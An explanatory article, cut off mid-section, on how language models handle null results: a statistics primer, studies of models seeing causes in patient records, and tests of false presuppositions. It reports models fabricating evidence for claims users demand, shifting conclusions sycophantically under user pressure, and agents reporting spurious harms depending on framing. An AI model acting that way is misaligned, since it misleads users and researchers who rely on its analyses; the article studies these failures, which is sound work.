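# How language models explain null results, and when they invent causes

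## What is a null result, and what counts as a fabricated explanation of one?

A study or analysis has a null result when it detects no effect. For example, treated and untreated patients in a drug trial may recover equally often, or a new message in a survey experiment may leave opinions unchanged. Null results are common in every empirical field, and people often misread them. Some readers take "we detected no effect" to mean "there is no effect". Others assume that something hid the effect they expected, and look for what it was.

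People now use large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to summarise papers, interpret statistical output and, increasingly, run whole analyses. The models learned to write from human text, and McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, argue that they also picked up human errors in reading statistics. A model given a null result may report it correctly, but it may also offer a fabricated explanation, meaning a cause or mechanism for an effect, or for the absence of one, that the evidence does not support. To tell a fabricated explanation from a reasonable one, a reader needs to know how much a given null result shows, which requires understanding four statistical terms.

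### Effect, p-value, confidence interval and power

Suppose doctors randomly choose 100 of 200 patients to receive a new drug, and 40 patients recover in each group of 100. An effect is the difference a treatment makes to an outcome, which here is the share of patients who recover. The trial's estimate of the effect is 40% minus 40%, or zero percentage points. The true effect is the difference the drug would make across all the patients who might take it, and nobody observes that directly. The 200 patients are a sample, and another 200 would have produced somewhat different counts.

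A p-value measures how well the data fit a hypothesis about the true effect, usually that it is zero. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the observed one, if the hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or lower. In the trial, the two groups did equally well, exactly as the hypothesis of no effect predicts, so p is 1, its highest possible value.

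That does not prove that the drug does nothing. The calculation assumes that the drug does nothing, so it cannot also give the probability that this assumption is true. Greenland and colleagues point out that even when p is 1, many other hypotheses remain highly consistent with the data. In this trial, testing the hypothesis that the drug adds 10 percentage points to the recovery rate gives a p-value of about 0.15, so by the usual standard the results are compatible with ten extra recoveries in every hundred patients.

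A 95% confidence interval contains all the effect sizes that such a test does not reject, those with a p-value above 0.05. Here it runs from about −14 to +14 points. Over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals built this way contain the true effect, but this does not mean that any single interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The interval is useful because it shows what the trial leaves open, which here is a wide range of effects, from raising the recovery rate to 54% to cutting it to 26%.

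Power is the probability, calculated before a study begins, that the test will give a significant result if the true effect is a given size. If the drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 45%, a trial with 100 patients in each group will detect the improvement only about 11% of the time. Reaching 80% power, a common target, would take about 1,500 patients in each group.

Now let the doctors run the trial again with 10,000 patients in each group, and let 4,000 recover in each.

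| | Small trial | Large trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in each group | 100 | 10,000 |
| Recoveries in each group | 40 | 4,000 |
| Estimated effect | 0 points | 0 points |
| p-value for "no effect" | 1 | 1 |
| 95% confidence interval | about ±14 points | about ±1.4 points |
| Power to detect a true effect of 5 points | about 11% | above 99% |

The estimate and the p-value are the same in both columns, so readers who are given only those two numbers can't tell whether a trial settled something or almost nothing.

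Whether ±1.4 points is narrow enough depends on which effects would matter. The smallest effect of interest is the smallest one that would change a decision. Researchers should fix it before they look at the data, because afterwards it is too easy to choose a figure that suits the result. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) gives an example from biology, in which a researcher comparing the heart rates of deer might disregard any difference below 10 beats a minute, because metabolic estimates based on heart rate are no more accurate than that. Suppose doctors would prescribe the drug only if it produced at least 5 extra recoveries per 100 patients. The large trial excludes an effect of that size, so its result is an informative null, meaning one precise enough to rule out effects that would matter. The small trial's result is an underpowered null, because the trial has too little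 data to tell no effect from a real one. Equivalence tests and Bayes factors make this kind of judgement more formal.

A null result is also distinct from a null effect, which is a true effect of zero or one too small to matter. The definition includes small effects because effects of exactly zero may hardly exist. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* argues that some true effect is nearly always present in a population, and that usually only its direction and size are in doubt. The large trial is good evidence that the effect is zero or too small to matter to a prescribing doctor, while the small trial is weak evidence either way. A result can also be null when the groups don't have the same outcomes. If 44 treated patients had recovered in the small trial instead of 40, the interval would have run from about −10 to +18 points, and the result would still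 have been null.

### Three ways to get it wrong

With these two trials in hand, it is possible to separate three errors that look rather different on the page.

One error is to invent an effect. The summary "the drug improved recovery by reducing inflammation" is wrong about both trials, since neither detected an improvement, and it also adds a mechanism. When a model does the analysis itself, the error can enter before the summary is written. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with four data-analysis agents, which are language models that write and run code on a dataset and report a conclusion. Adjusting the medical data for patients' characteristics before exposure recovered a null effect, but adjusting for their use of care and medication after exposure could produce a spurious harm. The right answer was "no" throughout, yet the agents built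 on Claude, Gemini and GLM reported harm more often when the task presented the exposure as alcohol than when it presented it as a vaccine, by 24, 44 and 56 percentage points respectively. The fourth agent did not follow that pattern. The invented harm came from an estimate that the agents had actually computed, but with a badly chosen analysis.

A model can also report the numbers correctly but invent a cause that supposedly hid an effect. In "The trial showed no difference, but missed doses masked the drug's benefit," the first clause reports the null result accurately. The second assumes a benefit that the trial failed to show, and the missed doses are a guess unless somebody recorded them. The small trial's result doesn't need this explanation, because a study with 11% power will miss a real 5-point effect about nine times in ten even if every patient takes every pill. Questions that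 presuppose an effect, such as "what hid the drug's benefit?", encourage this kind of invention.

The last error is the opposite one, overstating the null result. An example is saying "the drug has no effect" on the basis of the small trial, which is compatible with 14 extra recoveries per 100 patients. It is fair to conclude from the large trial that the drug has no effect of 5 points or more.

Human researchers often overstate null results, and the error is easy to mistake for scientific caution. Halsey reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant results as showing no effect. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of statistical tests are widespread even among people with advanced statistical education. According to *Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026), claims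 of no effect are very common in finance, and researchers rarely check how informative they are. These errors can add up across a literature. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each return a p-value of 0.10. None is significant, so a reader who only counts significant results will conclude that the five studies found nothing, but combining them with a standard formula gives a p-value of 0.01.

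Language models overstate null results too, under some conditions. McShane and colleagues showed models from 2024 a study summary in which one group of cancer patients lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis and another group 7.5, and asked which of four statements summarised the result best. They varied the p-value, which should have made no difference, because 8.2 is more than 7.5 whatever the p-value. ChatGPT 4 Turbo nonetheless chose the statement that the averages were no different in 588 of some 3,000 trials. When the answer options specified that they concerned only the study's participants, the count fell to 11. Much of the error therefore depended on how clearly the question separated the patients in the study from patients in general, though these models are now old.

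In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) instead varied the pressure on the model. They combined four ways of framing the request with four kinds of data and collected 480 responses. When the request pushed for significance and the data held an underpowered null, every response expressed more confidence in "no effect" than the data allowed. Factual errors clustered in that combination and one other of the sixteen.

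### When explaining a null result is legitimate

Null results have causes, and looking for them is ordinary scientific work. The p-value doesn't help, because a non-significant result may reflect a true null, a real effect in an underpowered study, or something ambiguous, as *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* explains. Kane (2024), in *More than meets the ITT*, gives seven reasons why a survey experiment might miss a real effect. *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers in governance and politics, covers similar ground for field experiments, and most of its entries include a paragraph on how to tell whether they apply. Asking how to tell whether a proposed cause applies is the main difference between explaining a null result and fabricating an explanation, as the drug trials show.

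Low power is the easiest case to check, because anyone can calculate it from the design. The calculation has to use an effect size chosen independently of the observed result, such as the 5 points above. Power calculated from the observed difference is only the p-value in another form, as Greenland and colleagues note.

Poor compliance is a better test of an explainer's honesty. Trials normally compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to go without, whether or not they took it, so patients who skip the drug dilute its measured effect. If the drug gives a 5-point benefit to those who take it, but only half do, the comparison shows a benefit of 2.5 points. This hardly matters in the small trial, which could not have detected even 5 points. But the large trial's interval of ±1.4 excludes even the diluted 2.5, so missed doses could hide a 5-point benefit there only if little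 more than a quarter of the patients took the drug. Anyone who blames poor compliance for the large trial's null is therefore claiming that compliance was that low, and pill counts or blood tests can show whether it was.

Dropping the patients who skipped doses and comparing the rest with the untreated group is a bad way to check, because it can undo the random assignment that made the groups comparable. Patients who take every dose may well have been healthier, or more careful of their health, from the start. Kane warns against similarly dropping inattentive respondents from survey experiments.

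A ceiling effect occurs when the outcome is already so good without treatment that it has no room to improve. Kane checks for one by looking at the untreated group. In the trial, 60% of untreated patients failed to recover, which rules out a simple ceiling effect. A model that offered that explanation would contradict the figures it was given. A subtler ceiling could still exist if most of those patients were beyond the help of any drug, much like the students EGAP describes who will rarely attend school whatever anyone offers them. But that is a new claim about the patients and needs its own evidence.

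A badly measured outcome can also hide an effect. EGAP imagines schools that define "on time" so loosely that nearly every pupil counts as punctual, so the data can show almost no improvement from a programme to reduce lateness. In the drug trial, one could check whether recorded recovery correlates with things it should, such as how ill the patients were on admission. If it does, bad measurement becomes a much weaker explanation for the null result; otherwise, the records are suspect.

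The explanation most open to abuse is that the drug helped some patients and harmed others, and the two effects cancelled out. This does happen. Kane suggests comparing the spread of outcomes in the two groups, since a treatment that pushes people in opposite directions should widen it. But with a yes-or-no outcome like recovery, the spread depends only on the share who recover, so equal shares mean equal spreads and the check is useless. Researchers can then look at subgroups, but any sizeable dataset contains enough of them that some will show a difference by chance. Kane advises naming the subgroups and the reason for choosing them before collecting the data. An explanation based on sex or age that appears only after a disappointing result has very little evidence to support it.

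A testable explanation refers to something that could have been otherwise, and it has consequences beyond the null result it is supposed to explain. Until somebody checks those consequences, an honest writer states the explanation as a possibility. "If many patients missed doses, the trial would understate the drug's effect, and the pill counts would show it" is legitimate. "Missed doses masked the drug's benefit" is a fabrication if nobody looked at the pill counts. Both sentences propose the same mechanism, so its plausibility doesn't distinguish them. The second is a fabrication even if the patients did miss their doses, because the writer was only guessing. A properly hedged explanation may turn out to be false without having been fabricated.

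*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), for example, examines whether the format of a written theory affects the program that a language model builds from it, and reports a null result for its main hypothesis. Its measure was a ratio, so a denominator stuck at its preset minimum could have distorted the result, but a check of 80 denominators found none stuck there. The programs might also never have moved the quantities they were supposed to move. An automatic criterion for this failed in 60 of 64 audits, but it required all five families of test cases to pass, so a single family at zero could have produced that count. Inspecting each family separately ruled out a general failure. The write-up reports only a null, with two candidate artefacts excluded and a third still open.

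Even in careful work, people look for excuses mainly when they dislike the result. They rarely check pill counts after a trial succeeds, for example. Kane acknowledges that motivated reasoning can bias the judgement of whether a check has been passed, and asks researchers to register their checks in advance so that they don't manufacture hidden effects while searching for them.

### Hallucination and sycophancy

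Fabricated explanation overlaps with two better-known failures of language models but differs from both. One is factual hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. If a model summarises the small trial and writes that 48 treated patients recovered, it has hallucinated a number, and a reader can catch the error by checking the trial report. A fabricated explanation can pass that check. Suppose a model writes that the drug blocks an inflammatory enzyme, that inflammation slows recovery, and that the drug therefore helped the patients in the trial. The statements about the enzyme and inflammation may both be true and easy to confirm in a textbook. The error is in inferring from them that the drug helped these patients, and a reader who checks the facts one at a time will miss it.

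Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want, so detecting it requires comparing answers to the same question under different pressure. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a test built on questions in African languages, follows up in several ways on questions that a model has already answered correctly. One follow-up repeats the question, another mentions a false answer and asks the model to verify it independently, and another presents the same false answer as correct. A model is being sycophantic if it keeps its correct answer when asked to verify the false one but abandons it when told the false one is correct.

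A fabricated explanation may well come from sycophancy. If a user says that a drug works and asks what went wrong with the trial, the model is likely to suggest missed doses. But a model can also invent a cause in reply to a neutral question, and pressure from a user does not always lead to the answer the user wants. In Balani and Panda's study, for example, a model that was given an underpowered null result and pressed for significance responded with an exaggerated "no effect".

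## Do language models see causes in data that show none?

Researchers can test whether a model invents effects by showing it data in which a supposed cause makes no difference, then asking how well the cause works. Psychologists have given people this test, called the contingency judgment task, for decades. Researchers began giving it to language models in 2024.

### The contingency judgment task

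*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes a typical version of the task. The participant plays a doctor and sees the records of 20 to 100 patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether they recovered, so there are four kinds of record.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | a | b |
| Did not take the drug | c | d |

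At the end the participant rates the drug, usually from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). Psychologists compare the rating with a measure called delta-P, the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it:

ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

This subtraction also gave the estimated effect in the two drug trials above, where ΔP was zero. A positive ΔP suggests that the drug helps, and a negative one that it hinders recovery.

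People often rate the drug's effectiveness well above zero even when ΔP is zero, which psychologists call the illusion of causality. The illusion is stronger when recovery is common or when most patients take the drug. Either condition produces more type a records, in which drug and recovery coincide, and people give those records extra weight. The illusion shrinks when experimenters tell participants to withhold the drug from about half the patients, because participants then see how many patients recover without it.

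The error can occur without human motives. Matute and colleagues also simulated the task with the Rescorla–Wagner algorithm, a simple rule that adjusts the association between two events after each prediction error. The simulated association rose at first and fell towards zero only after many trials, most slowly when both drug and recovery were common. A language model that receives all the records at once could count them instead of learning gradually.

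### Ratings from three 2024 models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, expected models to do well for that reason. They wrote 100 pairs of treatments and illnesses and generated ten scenarios for each pair, 1,000 in all. Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients, with equal recovery rates for the treated and the untreated. Some pairs had invented names, such as a medicine called Glimber for a disorder called Drizzlemorn, and some had placeholders such as "treatment A". Others used alternative medicine, and others used drugs that do work, such as paracetamol for fever.

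Each model had to answer as a doctor or medical researcher and rate how effective the treatment was, replying with only a number from 0 to 100. On this scale, 0 meant ineffective, 50 meant "quite effective" and 100 meant totally effective. Each model answered every scenario ten times.

| Model | Mean rating | Standard deviation | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 11.4 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 19.7 | 4.6% |
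| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 23.7 | 20.5% |

Models rated invented and placeholder treatments no lower than real ones, and if anything slightly higher. No model can have read that Glimber, an invented drug, cures Drizzlemorn, an invented disease, so knowledge of particular drugs does not explain the results, though a general expectation that medicines work still might.

A single run at the models' default settings gave nearly the same means. The paper also reports a run at temperature 0, the setting that makes answers least variable, but the figures published for that run match the ten-run figures to the second decimal. That looks like a copying error, so the temperature 0 run adds little evidence.

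### Do the ratings show belief in a cause?

Carro and colleagues conclude that all three models inferred causes that the data didn't support. The ratings are high, but several features of the task would have raised them however the models interpreted the data.

The only correct answer is 0, the lowest rating on the scale, so every error counts as an illusion. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2024) raises this problem for studies of people, who may avoid the endpoint or have no way to express a negative effect. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme values too. Their significance test doesn't solve the problem, because it tests whether the ratings centre on zero, and no rating can fall below zero to offset those above it. The usual form of that test would give a significant result even for a model that answered 0 in 990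 scenarios and 5 in the other ten. The case for an illusion therefore depends on how high the ratings are and how the models interpreted the scale.

That second point is hard to settle. Asking "to what extent" a treatment is effective suggests that it has some effect, and the prompts for experimental drugs added that the drug could potentially resolve the crisis immediately. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes that researchers often leave "causal strength" undefined for their participants, so a strange rating may come from a different reading of the question. A model might take effectiveness to mean the share of treated patients who recovered. In the 32-patient scenario that Carro and colleagues print, 13 of the 26 treated patients recovered, as did 3 of the 6 untreated ones. On that reading the answer is 50, which was the median rating for both Claude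 and Gemini. (The paper's summary of this scenario gives 80% recovery in both groups, which doesn't match the list, but ΔP is zero either way.) That would still be a bad answer because it ignores the untreated patients, but ignoring them is a different mistake from comparing the two groups and seeing a benefit. Comparing ratings between scenarios with high and low recovery rates would help distinguish these mistakes.

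The scenarios also involve few patients. With six untreated patients, the 95% confidence interval for the printed example runs from roughly −44 to +44 percentage points, which makes it an underpowered null. Even 100 patients, split evenly and with 80% recovering, would leave an interval of about ±16 points. The prompts also don't explain why some patients took the drug and others didn't. If doctors gave it to the sickest, equal recovery would suggest that it worked. A careful reader could therefore choose not to answer zero.

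A rating of 75 is much harder to justify. Even a reader who rules out harm in advance and considers every size of benefit equally likely should expect only about 18 extra recoveries per 100 after seeing those 32 patients. The main alternative to ΔP, psychologist Patricia Cheng's measure of causal power, doesn't support the high ratings either. It divides ΔP by the share of untreated patients who don't recover, so it is also zero here.

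A single rating also can't distinguish a belief that the drug works moderately well from uncertainty about whether it works. Lee, Chow and colleagues criticise the human task for this reason. The standard procedure relies on the assumptions that participants have no prior beliefs about the drug and that one rating captures what they learned, so the researchers measured a whole distribution of beliefs instead.

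I would put most weight on an omission, though: no scenario contained a drug that worked.

 

GPT-4o-Mini has ignored the data if it gives 75 both to a useless drug and to one that cures everybody. If it gives the second drug 95, it has used the data but misjudged the scale. Carro and colleagues leave positive and negative scenarios to future work, along with prompts that let a model reason step by step. Their own prompt made the models tally up to 100 records without writing anything down. The experiment establishes only that these three models, when they had to give a bare number, rarely or never reported that a treatment with no visible effect had none.

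### Headlines and superstitions

In an earlier study, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, the same group (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to everyday use. They gave the same three models 100 research abstracts, each about an absurd correlation from a website that collects them, and asked for a news headline for each. About 35% of GPT-4o-Mini's headlines and 34% of Gemini's presented the correlation as causal, with or without a hedge such as "may". Claude wrote the fewest causal headlines. When the user wrongly described the finding as causal, all three models wrote more causal headlines, and GPT-4o-Mini's rate rose most, by 17%.

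Within months, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) published a larger study of 1,000 abstracts, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, which has the same main title as the 2025 paper. When the models were given the role of a journalist, the share of causal headlines was 35.4% for GPT-4o-Mini, 28.9% for Gemini and 17.5% for Claude. An earlier study of press releases written by people had found exaggeration in 22%. Stating in the abstract that correlation does not imply causation did not reliably prevent causal headlines, and GPT-4o-Mini wrote slightly more of them with that statement than with causal wording.

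These abstracts report a correlation, so the error is reading it as causal, whereas the patient records contain no association. Headlines are also often playful. In the study of 100 abstracts, Carro and colleagues count "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" as a direct causal claim, which it is grammatically, but few readers would take it as sincere. The models also rank differently on the two tasks. Gemini gave the lowest drug ratings but wrote many more causal headlines than Claude.

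The larger study, which introduced the 1,000 patient scenarios, also included 100 superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Each came with two testimonies, one in which the misfortune came before its supposed cause and one in which something more ordinary explained it. The models then rated how likely the outcome was, given the cause. The average rating was 57 for GPT-4o-Mini, 27 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. But this question covers only the first term of ΔP and leaves out how likely the outcome is without the cause. People who haven't broken a mirror have bad luck too, so a rating above zero doesn't necessarily show superstition.

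### Benchmarks of statistical reasoning

Models can do better when they calculate. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 75 datasets built around common traps in causal inference. In one trap, two unrelated diseases appear linked because the data cover only hospital patients, and either disease can put someone in hospital. The models either read the raw data or wrote code to analyse it. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored highest, earning 41% of the available marks when it read the data and 43% when it used code. On the hardest questions, which gave no hint of the trap, code raised its score from 18% to 33%. Several small models did no better with code, or did worse, partly because their code failed to run.

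Many of these datasets contain real effects, so the scores do not measure how often models invent one. Two demonstrations in the same paper come closer to measuring this. In the first, Du and colleagues gave models data on a drink and changed only its name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged "HealthPlus" beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial every time, even when the data showed harm. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) similarly found that models relied on knowledge of the subject more than people did when judging causes. A familiar label can evidently decide a model's answer, though the invented drug names show that models can give high ratings without one.

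The other demonstration used real figures on research grants in the Netherlands. Du and colleagues asked whether the data revealed a bias towards male applicants, and every model they tested answered wrongly. Some attributed the raw gap in success rates to gender, while others invoked Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within subgroups. A careful analysis found no statistical evidence of bias within any discipline, and women were not applying disproportionately to the more competitive ones. The models may not have invented their unsupported explanations, however, because the researchers who first published the figures had also concluded that gender contributes to funding success. Finding no evidence of bias in any discipline also does not rule bias out, as with any underpowered null result.

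### Models from 2025 and 2026

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a contingency judgment test of any model released in 2025 or 2026, including reasoning models. Studies of how people and machines combine known causes do include newer models. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments closely tracked people's. But those studies give the model the causal relations, so they can't show whether it would have invented them.

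The closest evidence comes from *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026). The study compared nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, with 100 people on each of three tasks. In one, participants read about the good and bad deeds of two communities and chose a teammate from either. The larger community had 18 good deeds out of 26 and the smaller had 9 out of 13, so the proportions were equal. In a similar task, they chose between two companies. In the third, they rated how strongly two events were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain".

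| | Neutral answer | People | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 50% | 46% | 13% | 12% | 15% |
| Chose the smaller company | 50% | 40% | 9% | 43% | 31% |
| Rated connection between events | 4 | 4.34 | 5.54 | 6.24 | 5.37 |

The choices are weaker evidence of an illusion than they look. Having more information about a group is a reason to trust its record. A standard Bayesian estimate that starts with every proportion equally likely also puts the larger community slightly ahead, at 67.9% against 66.7%, so a model that always took the option with the higher estimate would choose the larger community every time. Mai and colleagues also ran a version in which the smaller community had the better record, and GPT-5.2 still chose it only 31% of the time. But the smaller community's lead was under three percentage points, and a cautious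 chooser might reasonably have preferred the longer record.

The ratings of connected events bear more directly on fabricated explanations. In one story, a burst of emails came before a decision about a promotion, and in the other, business owners met before prices rose. For these stories, the researchers included the comparison missing from the drug scenarios. GPT-5.2's average rating fell to 2.55 when the order of events counted against a connection and rose to 6.98 when records confirmed one, so the model clearly responded to evidence. A rating somewhat above 4 ("uncertain") is defensible for the original stories, since suspicious timing is some evidence, but their rating of 6.24 is much nearer to the rating for a documented connection than to 4.

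Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average rating of the ambiguous stories from 24% above the human average to 11% above it. Even without that instruction, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a larger one, averaged 4.14, slightly below the human average.

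## What do models answer when a question takes an effect for granted?

The patient-record tests asked models how effective a treatment was, which only suggests that it had some effect. But nobody can directly answer "Why did the treatment raise recovery?" without agreeing that recovery rose and that the treatment was responsible. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition. *Presuppositions of Questions and Commands* gives the example of asking why Rex started the fire. Every direct answer has a form such as "Rex started the fire because...", which presupposes that he started it, so the question presupposes it too.

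The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related definition by Belnap and Steel, under which a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when the statement is true. If the treatment made no difference, "Why did the treatment raise recovery?" has no true answer, even if the proposed mechanism is plausible.

Listeners often accept what a sentence presupposes, even when it is new to them. Linguists call this accommodation. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) describe how someone who hears "I have to take my dog to the vet" will usually accept that the speaker has a dog. A listener is less likely to accept that the speaker has a penguin after hearing "I have to take my penguin to the vet." Accommodation keeps conversation moving and does no harm when the speaker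 knows the facts. It becomes a problem when a user has misread a trial and the model doesn't mention it.

### Three possible replies

In the small trial from the first section, 40 of 100 patients recovered in each group. Suppose a user gives a model these figures and asks why the treatment raised the recovery rate.

The model can reject the question's assumption: "The trial doesn't show that the drug helped. Forty patients recovered in each group, though a trial this small could miss a real benefit or harm." The answer needs the caveat about the trial's size because saying "the drug doesn't work" would replace one unsupported claim with another.

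A model can accept the presupposition and explain the supposed effect: "The drug probably reduced inflammation, which gave patients a better chance of recovering." The user then has a made-up mechanism as well as the original mistaken belief.

A model can also answer while flagging doubt. "The trial found no difference, but if the drug does help, reduced inflammation is one possible route" keeps the result separate from the speculation. "The evidence is limited, but the drug seems to have raised recovery by reducing inflammation" sounds just as cautious but still accepts that the drug worked. A researcher who scores replies by looking for hedges could easily score the two the same.

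### What happens as the presupposition gets stronger

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries at five levels of presupposition. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza stands east of the Nile, the user asks the model to verify it at the lowest level and demands a report confirming it at the highest. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, two sizes of Qwen 3, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning on and with it off or minimal. A response counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim, disagreed with a false one, or stayed neutral on a claim with mixed evidence.

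GPT-OSS 20B without reasoning showed the steepest decline:

| Level | What the user does | Accuracy on false claims | Accuracy on true claims | Accuracy on all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Asks a neutral question | 72.7% | 46.8% | 59.5% |
| 1 | Tentatively accepts the claim | 59.4% | 66.4% | 62.3% |
| 2 | Treats the claim as established and asks for more | 47.9% | 62.6% | 54.8% |
| 3 | Requests an article supporting it | 30.0% | 69.6% | 49.4% |
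| 4 | Demands a report confirming it | 15.5% | 75.7% | 44.9% |

The fall from 72.7% to 15.5% applies only to false claims. The same model did better on true claims because it agreed more often. At the highest level, it agreed with 75.7% of true claims and failed to disagree with 84.5% of false ones. Some of those failures were neutral responses, but a user could still learn very little from the model's agreement.

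The two highest levels also change the task. A model that writes a one-sided report when told to might still deny the claim if asked about it. Levels 0 to 2 all ask for information, so the drop from 72.7% to 47.9% is a better measure of the effect of a presupposition alone. This comparison is still imperfect because one template for the "neutral" level asks to learn more about "how" the claim is so, which already takes it for granted.

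Reasoning raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. On false claims at level 4, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 29.6% for GPT-OSS 20B and from 36.5% to 55.2% for Qwen 3 8B. Even with reasoning on, the models failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of false claims at that level. At level 3, reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on false claims from 73.6% to 68.1%.

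Two smaller sets of claims are closer to the problem of null results. The first contains false scientific claims. Reasoning barely changed average accuracy across the levels for Qwen 3 32B (33.0% without it, 33.6% with it) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (42.4% and 42.3%), but GPT-5 Mini improved from 42.9% to 54.4%, the best result of any model. The second set contains health claims with mixed evidence, where the right response is to take no side, as with an underpowered null result. No model averaged above 26% on these, and reasoning cut GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy from 25.7% to 7.9%. These scores are less reliable because the language model that judged the responses agreed with human annotators least often about which ones were neutral.

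Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its written reasoning before supporting the claim. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report.

### Wording, plausibility and knowledge

Because those queries varied several things at once, they can't show which features of a presupposition make it hard to reject. Sieker and colleagues separated some of these features in a German-language test, part of the FLEX benchmark. Every prompt falsely placed a politician at another party's conference. The researchers varied the trigger (the word or phrase that carries the presupposition, such as "resent" or "after") and put each one in a plain question, a negated question or a question with a modal word such as "possibly".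 They also varied whether the event was likely at a conference, such as a speech, or unlikely, such as a magic show.

GPT-4o rejected 84.1% of the false presuppositions, Llama 3 8B 15.6% and Mistral 7B 2.4%. (The paper's text puts Llama's rejection rate at about 50%, but its table gives 15.55%, the only figure that makes the three categories of response add up to 100%.)

Plausibility mattered most. GPT-4o rejected 94.3% of presuppositions about unlikely events but only 73.7% of those about likely ones. Llama's rates were 19.7% and 11.4%, respectively. Embedding made no detectable difference to GPT-4o, but Llama rejected 20.5% of presuppositions in plain questions and 9.4% in questions with a modal. Across trigger types, GPT-4o's rejection rate ranged from 73.6% for possessives to 89.9% for verbs such as "stop", but trigger type had no significant effect of its own on either model's rejection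 rate. A drug that raises recovery is more like the speech, a likely event, than the magic show, an unlikely one, because drugs are meant to raise recovery.

A model might also accept a false presupposition because it lacks the knowledge to reject it. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* by asking the same three models about German parties' policies in two ways. A direct question might be whether the far-right AfD favours permanent border controls between EU states, which it does. The loaded version would be whether voters resented that it doesn't. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected only 38.1% of the false presuppositions in the loaded ones. It accepted 41.4%, and its remaining replies to the loaded questions were imprecise.

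That comparison overstates the gap. The correct answer to half of the direct questions was "yes", and GPT-4o got 89.5% of those right. When the correct answer was "no", which is closer to what rejecting a loaded question requires, it got 63.6% right. Knowing the answer did help GPT-4o reject the loaded version, but not reliably. When it had answered all six direct questions about a policy correctly, it rejected the loaded version on all three attempts in 52.7% of cases.

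Models may accept a false premise partly because the question is about something else. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, with questions such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The model tended to leave a falsehood uncorrected when the question was about something else, but not when the prompt stated the falsehood outright and then asked for the truth. Of the 25 facts tested, the model erred on 18 only when the question presupposed the falsehood, and on one only when the falsehood was put as a leading question. A why-question similarly asks about the mechanism and assumes the effect.

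These rates vary widely between models and tests. GPT-4o rejected 84% of false claims about conferences but only 38% of those about party policy. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that one model designed to run on users' own devices invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, while three comparable models did so for roughly 7% to 26%.

A high rejection rate isn't always a good sign either. Lachenmaier and colleagues didn't analyse loaded questions whose presuppositions were true, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods on questions with true and false presuppositions, and found that methods that caught more of the false ones tended to reject more of the true ones. It also classified 100 real questions from users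 of AI assistants, of which only about 13 rested on a false presupposition. A model that replied "the trial doesn't show that" to every why-question would be right about the small drug trial but wrong about every trial that did find a benefit.

### When the model does flag doubt

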